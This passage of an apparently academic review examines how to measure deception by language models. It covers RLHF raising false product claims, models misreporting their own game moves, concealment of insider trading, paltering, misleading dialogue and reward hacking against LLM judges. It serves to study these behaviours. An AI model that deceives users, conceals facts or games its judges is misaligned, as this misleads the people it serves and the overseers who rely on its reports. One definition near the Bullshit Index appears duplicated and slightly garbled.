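The shortened stories make the reading experiment a poor place to study knowledge. *Machine Bullshit* reports a better one, in which the researchers controlled what information the model had. An assistant helps a shopper who wants a particular feature, such as 5G. For the cheapest product, the assistant's private information says that the feature is present, says that it is absent, or leaves it out. The researchers made all three versions of 1,200 scenarios, and a language model classified what the assistant claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

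| Assistant's information about the feature | Claims it is present, before RLHF | Claims it is present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The full results, which also cover negative and uncertain claims, imply that the mutual information between the assistant's information and its claims fell from 0.47 bits before RLHF to 0.11 bits after. Before RLHF, hearing that the feature was present should have raised an informed shopper's credence that the assistant had information showing this from 33% to 73%. After RLHF, the same claim should have raised it only to 39%.

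When the prompt showed that the feature was absent, the assistant usually claimed that it was present. This case meets Taylor and Bergen's requirement that the truth be available, which the reading experiment mostly did not meet. When the information was missing, the assistant was in much the same position as the reading model, and it was even more likely to claim that the feature was present. The researchers call both kinds of claim deceptive, though under a stricter definition the second kind would be a bluff.

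They also conclude that RLHF increased false claims more when the truth was unknown, but this depends on how the increase is measured. The rate of false claims rose by 64 percentage points when the information was missing and by 56 when it was negative, and the odds grew about 21-fold and 16-fold. As a multiple of its starting value, however, the rate grew more when the information was negative (nearly sixfold) than when it was missing (fourfold).

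#### The Bullshit Index

To measure indifference, the researchers compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They put each statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and take the probability of the first token of its response as its belief, p. Its explicit claim, y, is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

"Machine Bullshit" measures how weakly a model's claims track its beliefs, so a model can score high without knowing that its answer is wrong. The index is 1 − |r|, where r = [(mean p when y = 1) − (mean p when y = 0)] / σ × √(q(1 − q)). Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, y is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the fraction of cases in which y = 1. The index is near 1 when the model's claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs, and near 0 when it consistently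 claims either what it believes or the opposite.

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 1 when claims hardly depend on beliefs. It is near 0 when the dependence is strong, either because the model is sincere (r near 1) or because it systematically says the opposite of what it believes (r near −1).

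Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a 90% chance of being true and the other half a 10% chance.

| Statements the model claims are true | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All the likely ones and none of the unlikely ones | 1 | 0 |
| All the unlikely ones and none of the likely ones | −1 | 0 |
| All the likely ones and 60% of the unlikely ones | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All the likely ones and 95% of the unlikely ones | 0.16 | 0.84 |

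The last row could describe a seller who doesn't care about the truth and says yes to nearly everything, or one who knows exactly which statements are false and lies about them because the truth would lose the sale. The index would be the same for both, and approval tends to reward one-sided falsehoods of this kind. If the model claimed that everything was true, the index would be undefined, because a correlation can't be calculated when the claims never vary.

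RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers interpret this as the model still having the truth but becoming less committed to reporting it. On the belief measure, the model could often still extract the fact when asked directly, so ignorance is a poor explanation for many of the false claims. But this result doesn't show that the model consulted the fact while talking to the shopper.

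Comparing statements with beliefs also misses paltering, which is misleading someone using only true statements. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the benefit users got from their purchases, holding the other kinds constant. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale after RLHF, which made it the most harmful of the four kinds. Ren and colleagues' benchmark deliberately leaves out omissions, so it would not detect paltering.

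### Misreporting one's own move

Taylor and Bergen avoid most doubts about what a model knows by making the state something the model has just done. In their games, a language model that hasn't been told to deceive chooses A or B and then sends its partner a message in its own words, after which the partner chooses. The model's choice is still in the conversation when it writes the message.

The researchers tested 18 models, with 144 trials per condition. The main game was competitive, so the model could gain by misreporting its choice. The researchers compared this game with conditions in which misreporting should help less or in which a prompt discouraged it.

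| Comparison condition | Models that misreported significantly more in the competitive game |
|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | 11 of 18 |
| Both players do best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |
| The partner has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| A reminder that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

Every model misreported in at least some conditions. The effect of changing the payoffs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons in only four models. Changing the turn order is a better test, because it keeps the payoffs the same and only prevents the message from influencing the partner. A drop in misreporting after this change is hard to explain as confusion.

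The highest rate of misreporting was about 50%. If a model misreports half the time whichever move it has made, its message carries no information about the move. The model would therefore fail a condition requiring its answer to vary with the state, even though the state is written in its context. A partner who believed the message would still be wrong half the time. The condition thus excludes some of the clearest cases of knowing misrepresentation, which is a good reason to leave it out of a definition of deception.

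The models in this study are no longer current, and the games did not compare models before and after RLHF. In two pairs of models, however, the version with extra training in reasoning misreported much more in the competitive game than its counterpart, which suggests that training matters. Taylor and Bergen do not say whether any of the models had intentions.

### From deceptive outputs to mechanisms

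Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and then denies having done so. These denials look deceptive, but what a denial achieves has no effect on whether the machine produces one.

Shkolnikov lists four mistakes that experimenters make when they infer the cause of an output, and tests for each on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

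A model's later report of a belief does not prove that it held that belief earlier. When Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE", their later answers were spread over all ten. The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the models could not have already settled on one option. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

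A sampled answer is not always the one the model favoured. Shkolnikov had models read an equipment log and answer a question about it, and measured their preference before the software picked an answer. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, and the model had ranked some of these below the true answer.

The third mistake is to assume that a model which favours a falsehood does so because it will mislead someone. In a simulated trading firm, the models had to say whether they had received inside information. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager reading the report already knew, and kept the payoff neutral. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. These differences were 59 and 25 points when the question was worded positively, but only 8 and 1 when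 it was worded negatively.

This result comes closest to showing use in the sense that matters for lying. The models' prompts contained the truth, and their preference for a false answer depended on whether the reader could still be fooled. The result does not show that RLHF caused this dependence, since Shkolnikov tested only finished models.

Finally, a deceptive strategy may not have originated with the model. Gemma and Qwen concealed much less when the prompt gave them a goal and a motive to conceal than when it spelled out the tactic, by 48 and 24 points respectively. Shkolnikov concludes that the origin of any strategy the prompt did not supply remains unknown, because it may have come from training data. The signalling-game definition still applies, because it depends on what reinforced the signal, not on who thought of it. A firefly's flash can likewise be deceptive even though the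 firefly did not invent it.

#### Can activations reveal a belief?

The experiment with secret choices gives researchers reason to be cautious whenever they measure a model's belief by asking it another question, because the question changes the model's state. This is less of a concern when the fact is in the prompt throughout, as in the shopping scenarios. Even then, the answer shows what the model can retrieve when asked, which may differ from what influenced its earlier claim.

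Reading activations directly avoids the extra question but raises other doubts. A successful probe shows that a classifier trained with the right labels can extract the information from the activations. A probe might also extract the length of a program, but nobody would infer from this that the model has beliefs about length. A probe trained on true and false sentences may learn to recognise common claims rather than true ones, since common claims are usually true. To tell which it has learned, an experimenter needs examples of common misconceptions and little-known truths.

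Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. DeVilling denies that they do. *Machine Bullshit* attributes "effective" beliefs to them, and Ren and colleagues treat consistency as enough to attribute beliefs for their purposes. Shkolnikov accepts that models may contain belief-like representations, and cites work in which changing activations changed how truthful the outputs were. Such interventions are better evidence than a probe alone, because they test whether the model uses the information. They still don't show that the model prefers a falsehood for its effect on a reader.

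The trained programming model would be a good subject for a combined test. An experimenter could first check whether the model's activations predict which of its programs will fail, then tell it either that the reader will run every test or that the reader will try only two simple ones. The model might write more programs that pass simple tests but fail hard ones when it expects the weaker check. If altering the encoding of failure removed that difference, there would be a case that the model knowingly exploits its readers. If the prompt made no difference, its persuasive errors would be more like the butterfly's markings, and its training would explain them.

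## Reward models and language-model judges as receivers

Asking a language model about its beliefs is very useful when the model is the receiver, although the answers are hard to interpret when it is the sender. The before-and-after experiment with people would take at least 60 hours of raters' time, whereas a language model that judges answers can give a probability before and after each of thousands of answers at little cost. If the experimenter leaves the model's first report out of the second prompt, it cannot influence the second report. The experimenter can also delete only an invented quotation from the argument and ask again.

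Querying one model a thousand times measures a single receiver very precisely, but it does not sample a thousand readers. The numbers that models output also mean different things for different kinds of model, and some are not credences.

### Why a reward score is not a credence

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models by giving each answer i a positive strength pᵢ and assuming that

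P(raters prefer i to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Strengths must be positive, so it is convenient to write pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), where the score rᵢ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(rᵢ) then gives

P(raters prefer i to j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Adding a constant c to the score of every answer to the same prompt turns each e^r into e^c × e^r, and e^c cancels. The predictions stay the same, so the preference data cannot determine c. The constant can differ between prompts, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Training the policy does not determine c either, since e^(βc) cancels when the ideal RLHF solution rescales its probabilities to add up to one.

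Suppose both answers to one question are right, both answers to another are wrong, and 73% of raters prefer the tidier answer in each pair. Scoring the tidier answer 1 and the other 0 fits these preferences perfectly for both questions. The training objective doesn't require right answers to score higher, though a real reward model may still tend to score them higher because it uses the same network for every prompt.

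Reward models give the probability that one answer is better than another, although the textbook describes them as giving the probability that a text is "of high quality". Getting a credence in correctness from their scores requires something that connects the scores to the truth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts scores to probabilities. An experimenter would build one by collecting answers with gold labels and estimating how often answers with a given score are correct.

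Training on pairs of right and wrong answers helps, but does not remove the need for an anchor. Suppose answers i and j are right with independent probabilities qᵢ and qⱼ. If exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is i is

qᵢ(1 − qⱼ) / [qᵢ(1 − qⱼ) + qⱼ(1 − qᵢ)] = oᵢ / (oᵢ + oⱼ),

where o = q / (1 − q) is the odds that an answer is right. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with odds in place of strengths, so each score is now the logarithm of the odds plus an unknown constant. A gap of one point could mean that the answers have a 95% and an 87% chance of being right, or a 5% and a 2% chance.

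A question with two options needs no separate anchor. If one answer defends A and the other defends B, exactly one is right, so a model trained on right–wrong pairs gives a credence in A directly. But this is the credence of a receiver given both arguments, while the raters in Wen and colleagues' study read only one.

### Classifiers and judges

A classifier trained on gold labels does not have this problem. The textbook calls such a classifier an outcome reward model. If it gives an answer a probability p of being correct, its training loss is −log p when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. For answers that are right a fraction q of the time, the average loss is

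−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. Adding a constant to the classifier's internal score would now matter. An extra point would turn 50% into 73% and make the loss worse if those answers were right half the time.

Outcome reward models usually give a probability at every token, so an experimenter can track how the estimate changes during an answer. They have no proper credence before the answer starts, because training ignores their output on the prompt.

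Some classifiers are well calibrated. The probabilities from *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) were close to the true frequencies after temperature scaling, a correction that divides the log-odds by a constant (here 1.75). An original probability of 90% becomes 78%. But because this classifier compares each answer with a reference answer, a persuasive argument can hardly mislead it. It is therefore a good source of gold labels but a poor receiver.

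A judge is a general-purpose language model that someone prompts to evaluate answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes how to read a probability from the distribution over its next token, before the software picks one:

P(yes) = (total probability of tokens meaning "yes") / (total probability of tokens meaning "yes" or "no").

If a judge assigns 45% to "Yes", 15% to "yes", 20% to "No" and the rest to irrelevant tokens, P(yes) is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. The verdict alone would be "yes" at either 75% or 51%. The same method works with "correct" and "incorrect", or with the names of the options.

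| Receiver | What its number estimates | Credence before the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | How often raters prefer one answer to another | No |
| Classifier trained on gold labels | How often answers like this are right | No |
| Judge asked which option is right | The probability of that option | Yes |

### A before-and-after example

Suppose a judge reads a story and a question with options A and B, where B is right. The experimenter asks the judge which option is right and records the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". Fresh copies of the judge then get the same prompt plus an argument for A, written by either the reference policy or the model after RLHF.

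| What the judge reads | Token "A" | Token "B" | Credence in B | Log score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone | 0.36 | 0.54 | 60% | −0.74 | – |
| Story and reference policy's argument | 0.46 | 0.46 | 50% | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| Story and trained model's argument | 0.76 | 0.19 | 20% | −2.32 | −1.58 |

Both arguments mislead the judge, which loses 1.32 bits more from the trained model's argument than from the other. The experimenter should repeat the test with the options swapped and average the results, in case the judge is biased towards one letter.

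The sizes of these losses depend on how well calibrated the judge is. If the judge is overconfident and its log-odds should be half as large, its credences in B become 55%, 50% and 33%. The loss from the trained model's argument then falls from 1.58 bits to 0.72. That argument is still the more misleading one, but by a much smaller margin.

### Calibrating a judge

Judges are often badly overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, one right and one subtly wrong. They measured confidence by asking the model to state it, counting how often ten repeated verdicts agreed, and reading the token probabilities. GPT-4o chose the right answer 49.7% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 39 to 47 percentage points, depending on the method. Token probabilities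 did no better than stated confidence for this model. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-235B, was right 77% of the time, with a gap of 12 points for stated confidence. Newer models may be better, but an experimenter would have to check.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, explain that checking a judge's calibration once is not enough, because a judge that is calibrated on one mix of questions and answers may not be on another. They asked 13 judges to state the probability that an answer was correct, in eight areas that included mathematics, programming and summarisation. The eight main judges, all with seven billion parameters or fewer, had an average Brier score of 0.41. This version of the score counts only one of the two states, so always answering "50%" would have earned a better score, 0.25.

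They then fitted corrections in one area and applied them in another. A correction with two adjustable numbers did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new area. They also proved that labels from the old area and unlabelled answers from the new one cannot guarantee calibration without further assumptions. Any strictly increasing correction leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so a judge may still rank answers well even when its probabilities are badly calibrated.

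RLHF also changes the mix of answers, which makes it hard to choose which policy to calibrate the judge on when measuring deception. Suppose that, among answers a judge rates 80% likely to be right, 70% of the reference policy's answers are right but only 50% of the trained model's are. If the experimenter calibrates the judge on the reference policy, it gives these answers a credence of 70%, and its mean log score on the trained model's answers is −1.13, worse than the −1 it would get at even odds. If the experimenter recalibrates the judge on the trained model, its credence becomes 50% and it no longer scores worse than even odds.

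A judge recalibrated on the RLHF model's answers is an informed reader, who can't lose accuracy on average, so recalibrating removes the effect the experiment is supposed to detect. To represent readers who have not adjusted to the new model, the experimenter should calibrate the judge on the reference policy's answers and apply the same correction to both models.

Estimates of the model's true accuracy need the opposite treatment. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects) on cases that people have labelled. If θ is the share of answers that are right, then

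share accepted = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

and the experimenter can solve for θ. Now suppose half of a model's answers are right both before and after RLHF, and the judge's sensitivity is always 90%, but its specificity falls from 80% to 60% because the wrong answers have become more persuasive. The share it accepts rises from 55% to 65%. Someone who corrects the second figure with the old specificity will conclude that accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. This mistake would make a more misleading model look like a better one.

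### Measuring false beliefs in conversation

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, come closest to applying the signalling approach with a model as the receiver. One language model talks to another over several turns, and a model then estimates what the listener believes. There are four tasks:

- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house.
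- A nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate some of a $2 bonus.
- Two agents bargain over books, hats and balls in a game called Deal or No Deal.

In the first three tasks, the state is a list of five facts, each true or false, such as whether the house has a garage. Write φ for the true values, b⁰ for the listener's beliefs at the start, bⁿ for the beliefs at the end and n for the number of times the speaker talks. The measure, called belief misalignment, is

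(1/n) × (‖φ − bⁿ‖ − ‖φ − b⁰‖),

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences over all the facts. A positive value means that the listener ended up further from the truth. In one house showing, the buyer began with two false beliefs and had none after three updates, so the value was (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67.

One of their examples shows why it helps to measure beliefs. A support agent is selling a cheap laptop that has a good processor but is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When asked about the screen, the agent praises a "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up believing that the laptop has everything they wanted. A judge that looked for deceptive statements found none, but belief misalignment was high.

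The measure resembles Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test but is coarser, because the researchers asked for a best guess about each fact as a single whole number rather than a credence. If a listener's real credence in a true fact falls from 90% to 55%, the guess stays the same and the measure does not change, although the listener has lost 0.71 bits. If it falls from 55% to 45%, the listener loses only 0.29 bits, but the measure counts one new false belief. Dividing by n also makes the same final error count for less in a longer conversation.

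#### A listener who trusts the speaker

Abdulhai and colleagues assume a naive listener, who expects each of the speaker's statements to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. When the speaker makes a statement, the listener multiplies the odds that it is true by (1 − ε)/ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a seller says that a house is big. A buyer who thought this 50% likely now thinks it 90% likely, and a buyer who started at 20% moves to 69%. If the seller does not mention the size, neither buyer's estimate changes.

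If a seller calls every house big when only half are, a trusting buyer gains 0.85 bits when the claim is true and loses 2.32 when it is false, an average loss of 0.74 bits. A buyer who knows how this seller talks ignores the claim and loses nothing. The measure therefore depends on the listener's trust as well as the seller's words. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would understate deception when the listener is sceptical and overstate it when the listener reads too much into small cues. They say that their own listener is rational and avoids these problems, but it trusts every speaker equally, which is rational only if it has no better information about them.

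It is reasonable to assume that someone meeting a new model trusts it, but ε should be estimated from data on people. The people who judged ages from photographs moved only from about 45% to 53% on average when an AI system agreed with the likelier answer, far less than the listener in the theory would with ε = 0.1. That listener learns only from explicit statements, but the models that played the listener also formed beliefs without them. For example, the laptop customer came to believe that the laptop had a touchscreen, although the agent never said so.

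#### Agreement with people

Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated how strongly five automatic measures correlated with these ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret: how far beliefs moved in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of statements a judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
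| Share of statements a judge calls false | 0.609 |
| A judge's rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment did best, with a correlation of 0.788, but with 60 conversations the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance. A more basic fault of deceptive regret is that it also rises when someone learns the truth. It was high in the house showing where the buyer lost both false beliefs.

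The people in this test observed conversations and judged whether they looked deceptive, but nobody measured whether the conversations would have changed the observers' own beliefs. The result supports belief misalignment as a measure of what people call deception, but it does not establish that the same things mislead model and human listeners.

#### The 43% figure

The abstract reports that models deceive in about 26% of turns by default, and that models trained with RLHF show deception "at a rate of 43% on average". *Deception in Dialogue*, a retitled version of the work, repeats both figures. The two figures seem to come from different measures, which would mean that comparing them does not show whether RLHF increases deception. Across the four tasks, the average share of statements that the judge called deceptive is 26%, while belief misalignment, which is a score from 0 to 1 and not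 a rate, averages 0.43.

On belief misalignment alone, the two base models average about 0.43 and the six instruction-tuned ones about 0.41. The two Llama models allow a direct comparison:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, base → tuned | Llama-3.1-70B, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
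| Deal or No Deal | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

Tuning made the models more misleading only when they were selling a house. Abdulhai and colleagues also name Deal or No Deal as a task where tuned models often become more deceptive, but in these two pairs the score fell or stayed the same. The tuned versions had supervised training as well as RLHF, so even the large increase in the house task can't be attributed to RLHF alone. Base models may also be bad at playing a seller.

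Raw scores in the house task ran from about −1 to 0.5 before the researchers rescaled them, and a raw score of 0 means no net change in accuracy. If they stretched this range evenly, no change corresponds to a rescaled score of 0.67. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.20 and 0.49, which would mean that buyers usually ended up better informed than they began. The tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.67, which would mean that it left buyers about where they started. If the researchers instead used a range symmetrical around zero, no change would be at 0.5, and the same seven models would still score below that point. These averages could include many conversations that misled the buyer, but they do not show that the typical one did.

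#### Training against the measure

Abdulhai and colleagues also used several methods to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,700 house-showing dialogues. PPO with a penalty for belief misalignment worked best.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
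| PPO with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The 77.6% reduction reported in the abstract is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11. That percentage depends on where the scale puts zero, so it does not mean 77.6% less deception. If the rescaling is linear, the raw score went from about −0.27 to −0.84, so the trained seller taught the buyer much more. Task reward fell by about a quarter compared with the tuned model. The researchers do not consider this loss significant, but a business that relied on the seller might. Filtering the training dialogues achieved part of the improvement with almost no loss of reward.

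Prompting the model to be truthful was less reliable. In the house task, the tuned eight-billion-parameter model's misalignment rose from 0.49 to 0.65 with such a prompt.

Training a seller on how well the listener's beliefs match known facts is harder to exploit than training it on approval, because the seller can't raise its score by convincing the listener of something false about the five listed features. It can still mislead the buyer about the roof or the neighbours, since nothing outside the list affects the score. Nobody tested whether people who talked to the retrained seller would also form more accurate beliefs.

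### Whether a model can be deceived

On Fallis and Lewis's definition, a receiver must have credences and respond to signals. It does not need a mind, and bacteria can qualify. A language-model judge asked for the probability that an answer is correct meets this requirement if the probability it gives tracks correctness well enough to count as a credence.

A language-model judge may fit the definition better than the human raters in Wen and colleagues' study, because a judge often supplies the policy's reward and those raters did not. If the reward is the judge's probability that an answer is correct, a more persuasive wrong answer raises that probability, which makes the judge less accurate and benefits the policy. Training then makes such answers more common. Skyrms requires the receiver to lose something, which would exclude this case because the judge loses nothing. That requirement would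 exclude annotators on a fixed wage for the same reason.

A Bradley–Terry reward model's score predicts which answers raters prefer, not which are correct. If raters prefer a flattering but wrong answer, a high score for it is accurate, and the policy has exploited the raters' tastes without misleading the reward model. If raters would reject an answer that gets a high score, the reward model is wrong about their preferences. Calling this deception is defensible as long as the state is defined as "raters would prefer this answer", but it does not show whether anyone has come to believe something false about the question being answered.

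### From model receivers to people

A model can stand in for people only if it makes the same mistakes they do, which is a different requirement from calibration to the truth. If people give a persuasive error an 80% chance of being right, the model should too. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical correction for this purpose, because a language-model judge's raw probabilities are unlikely to match the distribution of human ratings.

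In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the two-test reward correlated almost as strongly with raters' verdicts (0.59) as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63). If each verdict combines a judgment that all raters share with independent noise, nothing can correlate with a single rater's verdicts more strongly than √0.63, or 0.79. The two-test reward's correlation was about three-quarters of that limit.

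Some of this agreement would remain even if completely different errors got past the reward and the raters, because every correct program passes the two tests and raters are more likely to accept correct programs. The correlation among wrong programs matters more for deception. The increase in false acceptances is better evidence that the proxy's weaknesses carried over, because it comes from real raters judging programs selected to pass the proxy.

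The transfer can easily fail. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarisation model that learned to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap but were barely readable. People can reject an output when they can see that it is bad.

Recent comparisons of judges and people after reinforcement learning have had mixed results. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four judges favoured the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. The majority of human annotators favoured the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The judges picked a winner more often than people did, but when ties are left out, they chose the trained policy about as often (83% of the time, against 85% for people). The comparison was small and the annotators were not experts.

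*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared a judge with the paper's three authors, who each rated how harmful 150 responses were. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge scored 0.786 against the average of two human raters, and the third human scored 0.807. The judge ranked responses about as well as a person did but gave lower harm ratings in some settings, so it is better suited to tracking changes during training than to estimating absolute levels of harm. This is similar to the judges whose rankings carried over to a different task.

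A judge's agreement on existing answers does not guarantee that it will stay reliable when a policy is trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies to get high scores from the smaller judges. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the smaller judge assigned to each score's token.

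When the training judge gave a score immediately, its scores kept rising while the gold-standard judge's scores fell, a familiar pattern of reward hacking. When the training judge reasoned first, both judges' scores rose, which looked like real improvement. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to exploit weaknesses that the gold-standard judge shared. The same outputs also did well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where a small Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the original test of agreement, the fine-tuned judges with and without reasoning had been much closer to each other than these results suggest.

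Agreement from a second model judge is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good, because models can share blind spots that people do not have. Liu, Yu and colleagues had no human raters, so they could not establish how many of these outputs would have misled anyone. A reader would probably have noticed the problem, as the researchers did. Model receivers are useful for finding answers that might mislead people and for comparing many versions of an argument, but evidence that people were misled still has to come from people, who should judge answers produced after the training.
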